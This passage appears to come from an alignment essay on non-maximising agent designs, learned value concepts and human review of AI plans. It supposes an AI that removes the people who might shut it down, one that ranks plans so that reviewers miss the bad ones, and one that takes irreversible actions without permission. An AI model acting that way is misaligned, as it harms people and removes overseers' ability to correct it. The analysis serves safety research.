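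This enormous difference in tolerance depends on the AI already being nearly certain of success. A critic of designs that avoid maximising pointed out that an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still come into conflict with people, because they might shut it down before it finishes. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of that, getting rid of the people who could stop it raises its chance of success by up to 30 percentage points. The learned concept can then underrate the harm only about threefold before the AI accepts it. If the learned concept gives a harm no weight, the AI will accept that harm for any gain, however small the task.

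How the AI chooses among plans that are good enough matters too. If it always takes the plan with the highest chance of success, it is still maximising, and it may go to great lengths to gain the last thousandth of probability. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that researchers should put much more effort into designs that don't maximise any objective, and explores agents that have no utility function. One defender of such designs said in a discussion that explicit safety criteria, and not just random choice, should determine which plan the agent picks. Those criteria would also be learned or written concepts, so they would have their own mismatches, but the agent would have less reason to pursue them to extremes.

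In **plans that leave choices to people**, the AI suggests options or carries out instructions, and people decide what is good. These plans can tolerate quite large errors in the AI's concept of value, because people can reject a bad suggestion or reverse a bad result. In the table, reviewers who catch 99% of bad plans let the designers accept 100 times as many errors, which is equivalent to making about 6.6 more bits of search safe. This benefit is modest, and it would make almost no difference against 100 bits of search.

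The 99% catch rate also stops applying if the AI ranks its suggestions by how likely people are to approve them, because the search then favours the bad plans that reviewers miss.

People can make decisions only if the AI leaves the decisions to them, so these plans need accurate concepts of permission, manipulation and irreversible harm. Having far fewer concepts to get right than there are things people value is a considerable advantage, and Wentworth's list of substitutes for human values includes corrigibility for a similar reason. But the difficulties Byrnes describes with manipulation apply in full, and an error in one of these concepts can remove people's means of correcting all the other errors. The number of decisions also matters. An AI that takes 10,000 actions a day, and mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one once in a million actions, will do something nobody can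 undo about once every 100 days. If the AI is under pressure to be fast and asking for permission slows it down, training may make that mistake more common.
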